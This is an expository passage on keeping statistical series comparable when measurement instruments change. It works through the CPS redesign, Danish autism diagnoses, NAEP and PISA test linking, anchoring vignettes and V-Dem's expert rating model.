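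The word "layoff" had also changed meaning. Most people once used it for a temporary spell without work that would end when business picked up. Research showed that by around 1990 a majority used it for losing a job for good. The official definition still required people to expect to be called back, but the old questionnaire had no question to check this. The new one included questions on whether they had a date to return and, if not, whether they expected to be recalled within six months.

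To estimate the effect of the redesign, the government ran a parallel survey of 12,000 households a month from July 1992 to December 1993, using the new questionnaire on laptop computers. The main survey, with 60,000 households, continued with the old method, mostly on paper. The comparison suggested that the redesign would raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.5 percentage points, raise the measured share of women in work by 0.7 points, and lower the measured share of men in work by 0.6 points.

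In January 1994 the two surveys swapped questionnaires, and the parallel survey ran with the old one until May. It continued to show a higher unemployment rate than the main survey, though it should have shown a lower rate if the new questionnaire raised measured unemployment.

Polivka and Miller concluded that something about the parallel survey itself raised the rate, whichever questionnaire it used. Let m be the effect of the new questionnaire and p the effect of being in the parallel survey. The gap between the surveys (parallel minus main) is then

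before January 1994: p + m

from January 1994: p − m

m is half the difference between the two gaps, and p is half their sum. Polivka and Miller estimated m at 0.079 points and p at 0.41, which corresponds to gaps of 0.49 before the swap and 0.33 after it. The 95% confidence interval for m runs from −0.07 to 0.23 (standard error 0.076), so the redesign had no detectable effect on the overall rate. Most of the original half-point difference was an artefact of the overlap.

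That conclusion depends on an assumption, because two gaps aren't enough to determine every possible effect. Polivka and Miller listed three ways to make the problem solvable, which give very different answers when applied to the same two gaps.

| Assumption | Effect of the new questionnaire | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| The parallel survey had no effect of its own, and the new questionnaire worked the same way throughout | +0.49 | The old questionnaire found 0.82 points more unemployment in 1994 than it would have before |
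| The parallel survey had no effect of its own, and the old questionnaire worked the same way throughout | +0.49 before 1994, −0.33 afterwards | The new questionnaire's effect changed direction |
| Both questionnaires worked the same way throughout | +0.08 | The parallel survey always found 0.41 points more |

They chose the third, which is by far the most believable. Supervisors reported that interviewers on the main survey had heavier caseloads and less time to follow up with households that didn't respond at first. A separate model provided better support. It used payroll data and unemployment insurance claims to predict what the old method would have shown in 1994, and estimated the combined effect of the new method and new population weights at about 0.08 points.

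Adjusting the 1993 unemployment rate by the first estimate would have raised it from 6.8% to 7.3%, making an unchanged labour market in 1994 look like a half-point fall in unemployment. The five extra months of data from the swap revealed the error. Without them, making the parallel survey longer or larger would have increased the estimate's precision without correcting it.

Some categories also changed a lot even though the total was stable. The share of unemployed people classed as returning to the job market rose by 31%, and the share classed as looking for their first job fell by 38%. "Discouraged workers", who want a job but have given up looking, halved as a share of people outside the labour force, because the new definition required a recent job search and availability for work. The recall check had a smaller effect than the change in the meaning of "layoff" might suggest. It cut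 the laid-off share of unemployed men by 7%, but people who failed the check were then asked about job search and could still count as unemployed.

### A revised definition of autism

The definition of discouraged workers changed, which raises a harder question than new wording does. The definition of autism also changed in Denmark in 1994, when psychiatrists adopted new diagnostic criteria that treated autism as a spectrum and changed the list of symptoms. In 1995 the national health registers, which had recorded only diagnoses from hospital admissions, began to include outpatients. Recorded autism rose steeply.

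Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015), in *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, estimated how much of the rise came from these changes. They followed all 677,915 children born in Denmark from 1980 to 1991 until the end of 2011. Because every child was born before either change, they could compare diagnoses under the old and new rules within the same birth cohorts. A child born in 1985, for example, lived under the old criteria until about age nine. Their statistical model estimated the rate of new diagnoses and included each change from the date it took effect.

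| Change in reporting | Share of the rise explained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New criteria alone | 33% | 0–70% |
| Outpatient records alone | 42% | 14–69% |
| Both | 60% | 33–87% |

The first two shares add up to 75%, not 60%, so the explanations overlap and their shares shouldn't be added. The intervals are also wide. The new criteria might explain none of the rise or most of it, and the part that neither change explains could be from 13% to 67%.

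One of the researchers concluded in Aarhus University's *Altered diagnosis has led to growth in autism* that "you cannot really talk about an autism epidemic". The study shows that the recorded rise was not entirely a rise in autism. It is less informative about the remaining 40%, which could reflect more autism, or parents and doctors who had become readier to look for it. Growing awareness might also account for part of the other 60%, if it sped up in the mid-1990s. The study can't exclude this because it had no group that stayed under the old rules after 1994.

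In a true overlap, clinicians would have assessed the same children under both sets of criteria, as in the meta-analysis of successive American psychiatric manuals. Even then, the old and new counts would not measure the same thing. If the new criteria include children whom the old ones deliberately excluded, a splice can remove the jump from the chart, but the adjusted earlier figures become estimates of how many children would have qualified under a definition not yet in use.

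The outpatient change differs because it altered which cases reached the register, not what counted as a case. It also applied to mental disorders other than autism. *Temporal changes in sex‐ and age‐specific incidence profiles of mental disorders*, which covers more than nine million people in Denmark, found that the rate of first recorded diagnoses for any mental disorder rose from 28.9 per 10,000 person-years in 1970–84 to 63.0 in 2005–2016. It also found that administrative changes appeared to have affected this rate.

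### When the gap is not constant

A splice with a single d or r assumes that the gap between versions is the same at every level, in every group and at every date. Each part of that assumption fails in the real cases.

NAEP changed its long-running reading test in 2004 and gave both the old and new versions that year. Among 9-year-olds, the average score was 216 on the new version, 3 points lower than on the old one. The difference was 1 point at the 90th percentile and 7 points at the 10th. Haertel attributes the difference mainly to new arrangements that let more pupils with disabilities take part, which changed the sample. An analyst who lowered all the old scores by 3 points would therefore leave the weakest readers' old scores 4 points too high, creating a false 4-point decline in their later results. NAEP published both sets of results for 2004 and showed a break in the trend line on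 its charts.

The gap also varied between groups in the CPS. The new questionnaire raised the unemployment rate of men aged 65 or over by a factor of 1.69, perhaps because it asked retired people directly whether they wanted a job, but it barely changed the rate for people aged 25 to 54. In Denmark, according to Aarhus University, the new criteria affected boys considerably more than girls, while the outpatient records affected both equally. A single adjustment for all children would therefore distort any trend in the ratio of boys to girls.

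Analysts can estimate a separate gap for each group, though this may hardly change an overall total. When Polivka and Miller adjusted a dozen employment and unemployment series separately, they got an unemployment rate of 7.45% for 1992, compared with 7.47% from a single overall factor. But they warned that an ageing population could change the overall effect of the redesign. If older workers, whose rate rose by about 1.5 points under the redesign, grew from 3% of the labour force to 10%, their contribution to the overall gap would grow from about 0.05 points to 0.15, even if nothing else changed.

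Dates cause the most trouble when the old version is replaced because it had drifted. Suppose an attitude stays at 50% for ten years. The old question measures it correctly at first, but the meaning of a key word slowly softens, and by year ten the question gives 55%. The researchers introduce a better question, which gives 50%, so the overlap shows a gap of −5 points. The splice subtracts 5 points from every old result, so the series now starts at 45% and ends at 50%, a rise that never happened. Comparing the first old result with the new one, without adjustment, would have correctly shown no change.

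Splicing two series removes the jump where the questionnaire changed, but it can't remove a bias that changed gradually while one version was in use. For this reason the CPS adjustments become less trustworthy the further back they go. For several series, including women's employment, Polivka and Miller charted adjusted figures back to 1968. Whether the old questionnaire missed a woman's work depended partly on whether the interviewer took her for a homemaker, and there is no reason to think it missed the same proportion of women's work in 1968 as in 1993.

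Researchers can check whether the gap between the two versions has changed by running the old version again a few years after the switch, or by starting the overlap well before they need it. The check is expensive because it requires large samples. If two overlaps each estimate the gap with a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a 2-point change in the gap would usually go undetected.

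### NAEP's two tracks

NAEP's separate long-term trend test avoids some of these problems because it has kept to objectives written around 1980, so NAEP's managers do not need to estimate how each new curriculum affects the long series. The split from the main test began in 1984 for reading and 1986 for mathematics, and finished in the early 1990s, when the main test changed so much that it needed new scales.

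The Nation's Report Card's *About the NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly, because the questions differ and one test samples pupils by age and the other by school grade. However, *NAEP Trends* found that average yearly changes on the two tests from 1990 to 2009 were highly similar, with a clear difference only in mathematics at the elementary and middle school levels. This similarity is reassuring about reading and weakens the case for paying for two tests, although nobody could have known the trends would agree without running both.

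The second track cost money, and its content aged. Haertel recounts that the trend test ran almost unchanged through the 1990s, until some of its questions were obsolete. The science series ended after 1999 because its content was badly out of date and nobody knew how to write comparable replacements. A writing series ended because its results were unstable. The surviving tests cover mostly simpler skills, and they never had a full written framework, so Haertel found it surprisingly hard to establish what they measure. They also had to change in 2004, when a revision replaced reading passages, removed "I don't know" as an answer and stopped using tape recordings to pace the pupils.

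The trend test's greatest weakness turned out to be its dependence on repeated decisions to run it. The National Assessment Governing Board, which is in charge of NAEP, postponed the round planned for 2016, mainly to save money. In February 2025 the Education Department cancelled the test for 17-year-olds about a month before it was due to start (Blad, 2025, *Trump Admin. Abruptly Cancels National Exam for High Schoolers*). The tests for younger pupils went ahead, still on paper and with many questions from the 1970s (Carrillo, 2026, *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math*). The board then dropped the 2029 round. In May 2026 it restored some other cancelled tests, but K-12 Dive (2026) did not list the trend test among them. The board's schedule puts the next round in 2033. The latest scores for 17-year-olds date from 2012, so even if that age group is tested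 then, its series will have a gap of 21 years.

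## Repeating some items to link old and new tests

Running two versions side by side is awkward when a test takes place only every few years and each group of pupils sits it once. Testing organisations usually build the overlap into the tests instead. They carry some old questions over into the new test unchanged, and these *anchor items* show how the new pupils compare with the old ones. Testers call this the *common-item design*. (Test-takers who sit both tests can also provide the link, as AI models often do.)

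The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) is a well-documented example. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has used it since 2000 to test 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, usually every three years.

### A harder test or weaker pupils

Suppose pupils averaged 60% on a test in 2018, and a new group averaged 55% on a new test in 2022. Either the new test is harder or the new pupils are weaker, and we can't tell which from the two averages. Suppose, though, that both tests included the same twenty questions. If each group averaged 62% on those twenty, the groups are about equally able and the rest of the new test must be harder. If the 2018 group averaged 62% on them and the 2022 group averaged 57%, the new pupils are weaker and the tests are probably about equally hard.

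Percentages don't allow an exact adjustment, because the same gain in ability raises the success rate more on some items than on others. Testers therefore use the logistic model from the first section, which gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. They call estimating these values *calibration*.

Calibrating the two tests separately does not make them comparable because, as the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) notes, the model has no absolute scale. Analysts often define the scale by setting the tested group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of 0.4 then means 0.4 standard deviations above the average ability of whichever group took that test.

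### Mean-sigma linking

If the model holds in both groups, the two scales differ only by a stretch A and a shift B:

θ_old = A × θ_new + B

Difficulties are on the same scale as abilities, so the same formula converts them. *Mean-sigma linking* chooses A and B so that the anchors' converted difficulties have the same mean and standard deviation (sigma) as their difficulties on the old scale. Here are five invented anchors.

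| Anchor item | Difficulty, old calibration | Difficulty, new calibration | New difficulty after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

1. The stretch is the ratio of the standard deviations: A = 1.20 / 1.00 = 1.2.
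2. The shift makes the means agree: B = 0.4 − 1.2 × 0.0 = 0.4.
3. A pupil who scored 0.5 on the new scale gets 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.0 on the old one.

PISA originally set its scale so that pupils in OECD countries averaged 500 with a standard deviation of 100. On a scale like that, this pupil would score 600.

The new group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on its own scale, so on the old scale it has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The new pupils are better on average and more varied, which is why the anchors looked easier in the new calibration although nobody had changed them.

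Converting an item to the old scale also requires dividing its discrimination by A. A new item with a = 1.2 and b = 0 has a = 1.0 and b = 0.4 on the old scale. The pupil's chance of solving it is 65% on either scale, because converting the units can't change how anyone answers.

### Matching curves and freezing old values

Mean-sigma linking uses only the difficulties, and it treats an error in any of them as equally important. Suppose one calibration puts a very hard item at b = 4 and another puts it at b = 5. With a = 1.5, a pupil at θ = 1 has a 1.1% chance of solving it under the first calibration and a 0.2% chance under the second. It is hard to tell from ordinary pupils' answers which value is right, but with five anchors the one-point difference moves the mean by 0.2.

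*Characteristic-curve methods* avoid this by choosing A and B so that pupils at each ability level have nearly the same predicted chance of solving the anchors under both sets of values. The Haebara method compares these chances item by item, while the Stocking–Lord method compares the expected total score on all the anchors. Both use the discriminations as well as the difficulties, and an item that almost nobody solves has little influence on the result.

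*Fixed-parameter calibration* does not use A and B. Analysts keep the anchors at their old values and estimate everything else. In the example, they would enter −1.3, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.3 as known difficulties, along with the old discriminations. The software would then find the ability distribution that best fits the new pupils' answers, with an average of about 0.4, and place the new items on the same scale. If half the pupils at θ = 1 solve a new item, its difficulty is 1.

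PISA used this method in 2018 and 2022. The frozen values came from a large exercise in 2015, in which analysts calibrated the items from every cycle so far on common scales. According to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales*, the analysts first fixed the old items at their earlier values, then released some of them where pupils' answers didn't fit. Checking the fit is essential because a frozen value stays the same however badly it fits, so analysts can miss the problem unless they look for it. Discrepancies are easy to see with separate calibrations, which produce two difficulty estimates for each anchor.

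### Choosing the anchors

A link needs enough anchors, because each item's difficulty can change a little for reasons specific to that item. Suppose these changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The error in the average is then 0.2 / √n, where n is the number of anchors, so testing more pupils does not reduce it. With five anchors, the error is 0.09, or 9 points on a scale like PISA's. PISA's 2022 mathematics test reused 74 of its 234 items, which would give an error of 0.023, or about 2 points. Its reading and science tests that year consisted entirely of old items.

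The anchors should also cover the range of difficulty. If all five had difficulties between 0.3 and 0.5, a small estimation error could greatly change the ratio of their standard deviations, and the conversion would be unreliable for very strong and very weak pupils.

The repeated items, or anchors, have to represent the content of the whole test. If all the anchors are algebra questions and pupils have improved only at statistics, the link won't show the improvement. Adding new statistics questions wouldn't fix this, because analysts estimate their difficulty from the new pupils' answers. If pupils everywhere find those questions easy, analysts will rate the questions as easy rather than detect an improvement. New questions can still change how countries compare with one another. The OECD makes the related point that the 2018 and 2022 mathematics results partly reflect how pupils compared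 with those elsewhere on skills that the new test emphasised.

Anchors should also stay in similar positions, since pupils get tired or run short of time. In PISA's 2022 creative-thinking test, the average success rate was about 5 percentage points lower when questions came in the last of four half-hour blocks than in the first. Moving an anchor from the start to the end would make it look harder and the new pupils look weaker than they are. PISA deals with this by varying the order across pupils.

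### When anchors change

*Item parameter drift* is a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination for people of the same ability. One example is the acid rain question that became easier once the subject was in the news. Items can also become easier when someone posts them online, or harder when they go out of date, as a question about using a telephone directory would.

Teaching is a less clear-cut cause. Easier anchors reflect real learning if schools teach statistics better and pupils improve on all kinds of statistics questions, but the same gain is drift if teachers have drilled pupils on the type of question the anchors use. The answers to the anchors look alike in both cases.

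Suppose anchor 5 in the table leaked before the new test, so its new difficulty is 0.5 instead of 1.5. Mean-sigma linking now gives A = 1.61 and B = 0.72. The pupil who should get 1.0 gets 1.53, which is 53 points too high on a scale like PISA's.

To find such an item, analysts convert all the new difficulties and compare them with the old ones. Anchor 5 has the largest discrepancy, at 0.77, but anchor 4 is also off by 0.63 because the leak has distorted the conversion. Once they drop anchor 5 and recalculate, the other four agree to within 0.1, while anchor 5 is 1.4 below its old difficulty. The pupil's score becomes 0.90, which is much closer to 1.0 but still off by the equivalent of 10 points on a scale like PISA's. The link has also lost its only very hard item.

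This procedure assumes that most anchors have stayed the same. Suppose instead that coaching has made anchors 1, 2, 4 and 5 easier by 0.5 on the new scale and only anchor 3 is unchanged. Using all five, the analysts estimate the new group's average as 0.87 on the old scale instead of the correct 0.40. They then drop anchor 3, the only good one, because it has the largest discrepancy. The remaining four agree to within 0.1, which looks like a success, but the estimated average has risen to 1.00.

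Analysts judge whether an anchor has drifted by comparing it with other anchors, which is circular. If every anchor drifts in the same way, they will find no discrepancy, as in the earlier proof about drift shared by all items. Detecting shared drift requires information from outside the answers, such as whether a question has appeared online or in a textbook. Analysts can also publish the trend with and without the suspect items, so that readers can see how much the result depends on including them.

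PISA identifies misfitting items statistically. For each combination of country and language (116 on the computer-based test in 2022), analysts compare an item's actual success rate at each ability level with the rate the model predicts. If the typical gap is above 12 percentage points, they give that group its own values for the item, which is the partial invariance described in the earlier section on measurement invariance. In the rare cases where the gap is above 40 points, they drop the item for that group. An item that had become 10 points easier at every level would pass, so many moderate drifts in the same direction could still bias a country's trend.

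### PISA's link errors

The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives these link errors, in PISA points, for comparisons with 2018. Each subject's comparisons go back only to the cycle in which it was first PISA's main focus.

| Earlier cycle | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.04 | – | – |
| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | – |
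| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |

If a country's average reading score has a standard error of 2.5 in both 2015 and 2018, the previous section's formula gives the change a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5² + 3.93²) ≈ 5.3. The score would have to change by more than 10 points for the change to be statistically significant, compared with 7 points if the link between the tests added no error. For scale, the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that pupils of about the age PISA tests gain 20 points in a year of schooling.

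Link errors don't grow steadily with the time between cycles, because the OECD compares each earlier cycle directly with 2018 instead of adding up a chain of links. Changes to the test seem to matter more than time. Science has a link error of 1.51 with 2015, but 4.01 with 2012, before PISA moved to computers. Reading's link error with 2015 is not similarly small, perhaps because the 2018 reading test had a new framework and adapted to each pupil's earlier answers.

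Link errors affect only some comparisons. An error in the link shifts boys' and girls' scores equally, so it does not change the gap between them.

To calculate a link error, the OECD takes the countries' published averages from an earlier cycle and compares them with the averages that the new calibration gives for the same old data. Suppose the differences for five countries are +3, −2, 0, −4 and +3 points. Their squares average 7.6, and the square root of that is a link error of about 2.8. (PISA uses a variant that limits the influence of outlying countries.)

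This calculation assumes that the differences average zero across countries, because analysts line up the two scales after calibrating them. A drift that raised scores by the same amount everywhere would therefore not increase the link error. The OECD still uses the link error as the uncertainty of the whole scale's position, including for trends in the international average. I think the published figures are only a lower limit on that uncertainty.

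### What changed in 2015

In 2015 most countries taking PISA moved from paper to computers. PISA also adopted a more flexible statistical model and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong. Suppose a pupil answers 20 of 30 questions, gets 14 right and runs out of time. She scores 47% under the old rule and 70% under the new one, which treats the last 10 questions as if she had never been given them. PISA's scores aren't simple percentages, but the new rule still helps countries with many slow, accurate pupils. The OECD kept its past results rather than replacing them with re-estimated ones, and allowed for the changes through the link error.

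Average science scores in OECD countries fell by 8 points between 2012 and 2015, with falls of 17 points in Ireland and 15 in Germany. Mathematics scores fell by 8 points in Germany but rose by 16 in Sweden. If using a computer lowered scores equally everywhere, it can't explain why countries moved in opposite directions, but its effect may have differed between countries. Ward reports in *Why Pisa changes may make its results incomparable* that the share of high scorers in mathematics fell in all the top-ranked countries. Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA, accepted that the new way of delivering the test could explain the falls.

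It is appropriate to report a larger standard error after such a change, but this does not correct a bias. If using a computer lowered Irish pupils' scores by 10 points, Ireland's trend would still be 10 points too low, with a wider interval around it. To measure that effect, random groups of pupils must take the paper and computer versions in the same year, as in the bridge studies of the previous section.

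Link errors matter less for the later falls in scores, which are larger. Up to 2018, the OECD average never changed by more than four points in mathematics or five in reading between consecutive cycles, OECD figures show. Changes that small are not statistically significant with a link error like the 3.93 points for reading between 2015 and 2018. Mathematics then fell by almost 15 points between 2018 and 2022, and reading by about 10. By 2025, the declines since 2015 had reached 22 points in mathematics and 28 in reading, according to the OECD. Even with a link error of 7.77 points, the largest in the table, both declines since 2015 would be statistically significant.

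A drift common to all countries could still account for part of them. If pupils had stopped trying on PISA tests or had trouble with the computers, science scores should have fallen too, but their average did not change significantly from 2018 to 2022 or from 2022 to 2025. A cause affecting the whole test is therefore unlikely, though the reading and mathematics anchors could still have drifted.

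### Equating and weaker links

*Equating* is the strictest kind of link. It makes scores from two tests interchangeable, so it shouldn't matter which one someone takes. The tests must measure the same construct with equal reliability, and the conversion between their scores must work in both directions and for every group of test-takers.

Equal reliability matters even if the two tests' average scores agree, because random error affects who reaches a cut-off, as in the earlier depression example. A pupil who expects to fall just short of the pass mark has a better chance of passing on the less reliable test.

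Weaker links connect tests with different content. One kind predicts a pupil's score on one test from their score on another. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, a pupil who is 1 standard deviation above average on test A is predicted to be 0.8 standard deviations above average on test B. Predicting back from that score on B gives 0.64 on A, not the original 1, so the scores are not interchangeable.

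Another kind, called a *concordance*, pairs scores that the same percentage of test-takers reach. It can convert scores in either direction, but it may apply only to the group that produced it. Suppose test A is half algebra and half geometry, while test B is all algebra. Pupils who average 50 in both subjects average 50 on both tests. If their schools then teach more algebra and their algebra average rises to 60, they average 55 on test A and 60 on test B. The old pairing of 50 with 50 no longer holds, although neither test has changed. A concordance is therefore risky for measuring a trend, because pupils' mix of skills is likely to change over time.

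PISA's 2022 mathematics test kept many old items but followed a revised framework. To check whether the test still measured one construct, analysts fitted a model that treated ability on the old items and ability on the new ones as separate traits. A single-trait model achieved 99.8% of the two-trait model's improvement in fit over a model with no common ability. Group averages on the two traits correlated at 0.91 to 0.99. This is strong evidence that the old and new items belonged on one scale in 2022. Measuring the trend from 2018 also requires that the old items were equally hard in both years for pupils of the same ability, which this analysis can't show.

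## Correcting for respondents whose standards shift

A repeated maths question can serve as an anchor because its correct answer is the same in both years, but a question about how much say people have in government has no correct answer. If people begin to call "some say" what they used to call "little say", the average rises even though nobody has gained influence. This is called recalibration. When it affects every rating question in a survey equally, comparing the questions with one another won't reveal it.

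*Anchoring vignettes* give respondents something fixed to rate. Each one is a short description of a hypothetical person, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) set out the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, mainly to compare countries. One of their topics was political efficacy, meaning how much say people have in getting the government to deal with issues that interest them. They wrote five vignettes about people without clean drinking water, including these three:

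- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to act and looks likely to win.
- Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for the opposition, because the government is certain to win.
- Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

Jane has no more influence in 2025 than she had in 2015. If people rate her higher in 2025, the most likely reason is that they now use the scale differently.

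### Placing people among the vignettes

The simplest correction ignores the numbers that people give and records only where they place themselves among the vignettes. Let y be a respondent's rating of herself, and let z₁ to z_J be her ratings of the J vignettes, from the least influential person to the most. Her corrected score C is

C = 1 if y < z₁

C = 2 if y = z₁

C = 3 if z₁ < y < z₂

and so on up to

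C = 2J + 1 if y > z_J

With three vignettes, C runs from 1 to 7. An invented respondent answers in two waves, on a scale from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say).

| Her rating of | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moses | 1 | 2 |
| Jane | 2 | 3 |
| Alison | 4 | 5 |
| Herself | 3 | 3 |
| Corrected score C | 5 (between Jane and Alison) | 4 (equal to Jane) |

The respondent rates herself 3 both times, so the raw series shows no change. But she rates the people in the vignettes higher the second time, so her influence has fallen relative to theirs.

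Whole-number scales make the correction coarse. If she had rated Jane, Alison and herself 3, her self-rating would tie with both vignettes, and C could be anything from 4 to 6.

A continuous scale avoids this, and then two vignettes are enough. Suppose a respondent turns any actual level μ into a rating with her own straight line, a + bμ. If the lower vignette's level is 0 and the higher one's is 1, she rates them z₁ = a and z₂ = a + b. Her own level is then

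μ = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

Neither a nor b appears in the result. Someone who rates the vignettes 4 and 8 and herself 6 scores 0.5, halfway between them. If she later becomes stricter and rates the vignettes 3 and 5 and herself 4, she still scores 0.5, although her self-rating has dropped by two points.

### China, Mexico and an eye chart

In 2002, King and colleagues tried the political vignettes on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican states. Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election, and China had seen nothing similar. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents did. The correction reversed this order, and it showed that 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes.

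A statistical model of the same answers traces the reversal to differences in the thresholds at which people move from one answer to the next. The model estimates these thresholds and lets them vary by country, age, sex and education. Without the vignettes, political efficacy appeared to be 0.67 standard deviations higher in China than in Mexico, but with them it was 0.36 lower. The threshold between "no say" and "little say" was about one standard deviation lower in China, so Chinese respondents needed much less influence before saying they had a little.

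The researchers had no independent measure of political efficacy, so they could judge the result only by what they knew about the two countries. Eyesight can be tested directly, so they also asked people in China and Slovakia how well they could recognise someone across a road, added vignettes about other people's vision, and gave half of the respondents an eye-chart test. On the eye-chart measure, where 6 is normal and higher is worse, Slovaks averaged 8.0 and Chinese respondents 10.8. Self-ratings were almost the same in both countries, but after correction with the vignettes, Chinese eyesight came out 0.46 standard deviations worse. The correction was in the right direction, but we can't tell whether it was the right size because the eye-chart results and corrected ratings are in different units.

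### What the correction assumes

*Response consistency* is the assumption that people judge themselves by the same standard as they judge the vignettes. It fails if someone who feels inferior to Alison sets a higher bar for saying she has "a lot of say" herself than for saying Alison does. It could also fail if a respondent who is nervous about criticising her government overstates her own influence but rates Moses's frankly. In that case the corrected Chinese scores would still be too high, and the real gap with Mexico would be larger than the estimate.

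*Vignette equivalence* is the assumption that everyone pictures the same level of the attribute in a given vignette, apart from random error. King and colleagues found that it failed in an early trial, when they considered using a person who could run 20 kilometres as an example of good health. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometres.

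That mistake would put the vignettes in the wrong order, which analysts can look for. In the China and Mexico data, the five political vignettes came out in the order the researchers had intended. But checking the order can't reveal a misreading that affects all the vignettes equally. If people in one country imagined every character as somewhat more powerful than people in the other did, the order would stay the same but the comparison would be biased.

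Both assumptions concern how people use the answer scale. Even if both hold, vignettes can correct for beta change but not for construct drift, in which the question itself comes to mean something else. If "say in government" once meant influence through elections and now means having a relative in the ministry, a respondent's position relative to Jane no longer measures what it did.

Later research found that both assumptions can fail. In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Bago d'Uva and colleagues studied older people in England, for whom they also had objective measures of physical and mental functioning. They tested vignette equivalence by checking whether different kinds of people saw the same distance between two vignettes. To test response consistency, they estimated people's thresholds from the objective measures and compared these with the thresholds implied by the vignettes. The data contradicted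 both assumptions for both kinds of functioning, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

Defenders can cite better results, also from 2011, when van Soest and colleagues found that vignettes brought Irish students' ratings of their own drinking closer to the amounts they reported drinking. King and colleagues had claimed only a partial remedy, and they noted that researchers can make the assumptions hold better by rewriting vignettes that people misunderstand. Uncorrected ratings also depend on the assumption that everybody has the same thresholds, and the eye chart shows how badly that assumption can fail.

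Still, a flawed correction can add more error than it removes. Suppose two groups' thresholds differ by 0.2, but one group imagines the vignette characters as 0.5 worse off than the other does. The raw comparison is then wrong by 0.2 and the corrected one by 0.5. Researchers who use vignettes should publish both the raw and corrected results, for the same reason that they should publish a spliced series alongside the original ones.

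### How V-Dem adjusts its experts' ratings

The closest precedent for a long-running expert survey on a contested concept is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem). More than 4,200 experts have rated countries for it, usually about five for each country and year. They answer narrower questions rather than rating "democracy" directly, and V-Dem combines the answers into indices. One question covers political killings, on a scale from 0 (systematic) to 4 (none). A country gets a 2 if such killings happen "occasionally" and a 3 if there are "a few isolated cases", so two experts who know the same facts could easily choose different answers.

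Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* how the project deals with this. An expert perceives a country's true level z with some error e, and compares what she perceives with her own thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄. She gives the country a 3 if

τ₃ < z + e ≤ τ₄

Suppose a country's true level is 0.6 and experts' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. An expert whose third threshold is 0.2 will rate the country 3 or higher about 79% of the time, while one whose third threshold is 1.0 will do so about 21% of the time. A plain average of ratings would therefore depend on which experts took part.

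Estimating the thresholds requires cases that several experts have rated. Experts on the same country usually share decades of such cases, but experts on different countries share few, because most people know only one country well enough to rate it. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, and others to rate several more countries for a single year, usually 2012. Since 2016, every round of the survey has also included vignettes about imaginary countries, which anyone can rate. If an expert on Norway gives an imaginary country a 2 and an expert on Chad gives it a 3, that is evidence that the Norway expert is stricter, and the model will treat a 3 from her as a sign of a higher level than a 3 from the Chad expert.

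These links are still sparse. Where they are missing, the model relies mostly on the experts' average ratings, which in effect assumes that all experts have the same standards. V-Dem also rewrites vignettes when experts disagree too much about how to order them.

V-Dem has good evidence that an expert's standards depend on the period she has in mind. Its historical experts mostly cover 1789 to 1920, while its contemporary experts start in 1900. Both groups rated the years from 1900 to 1920, and many of the historical experts gave them higher scores than the contemporary experts did. Pemstein and colleagues suggest that experts who study the nineteenth century, when most countries were less democratic, come to expect less.

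The project corrects for this with something close to an additive splice. Suppose contemporary experts give a country an average of 1.5 for 1900 to 1920 and its historical expert gives it 2.1. The model lowers that expert's ratings by 0.6 when it forms its starting estimate for earlier years, so a 2 for 1850 counts as a 1.4. It combines this estimate with her actual rating and with what the vignettes show about her thresholds. V-Dem had a similar concern about new recruits who rated only recent years, so since 2020 it has asked them to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. Their ratings have been closer to those of the original experts.

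### Have the experts become harsher?

All of these adjustments compare experts with one another, so they work poorly if all experts' standards shift together. If all experts raised all their thresholds by the same amount in the same year, their ratings would look the same as if every country had really declined. The same problem arises when all the items in a scale drift together.

This possibility matters because V-Dem's scores have been falling. Its 2023 report announced that the average world citizen had no more democracy in 2022 than in 1986. Little and Meng questioned that picture in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked for measures that require little judgement, and found few signs of a global decline:

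- Governing parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s.
- The winners' share of votes in presidential elections, and of seats in legislatures, has tended to fall.
- Between 2000 and 2018, 234 leaders reached a term limit. Sixty of them made a serious attempt to stay and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over time.
- The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

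Little and Meng also combined twelve objective measures, leaving out those on journalists, into an index. The index mostly kept rising after 2000, while the averages from V-Dem and from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, fell modestly. Little and Meng suggest that heavy news coverage of threats to democracy may have made experts more aware of abuses or less tolerant of them. In their model, the change in the average score is the real change plus the change in the bias that experts share.

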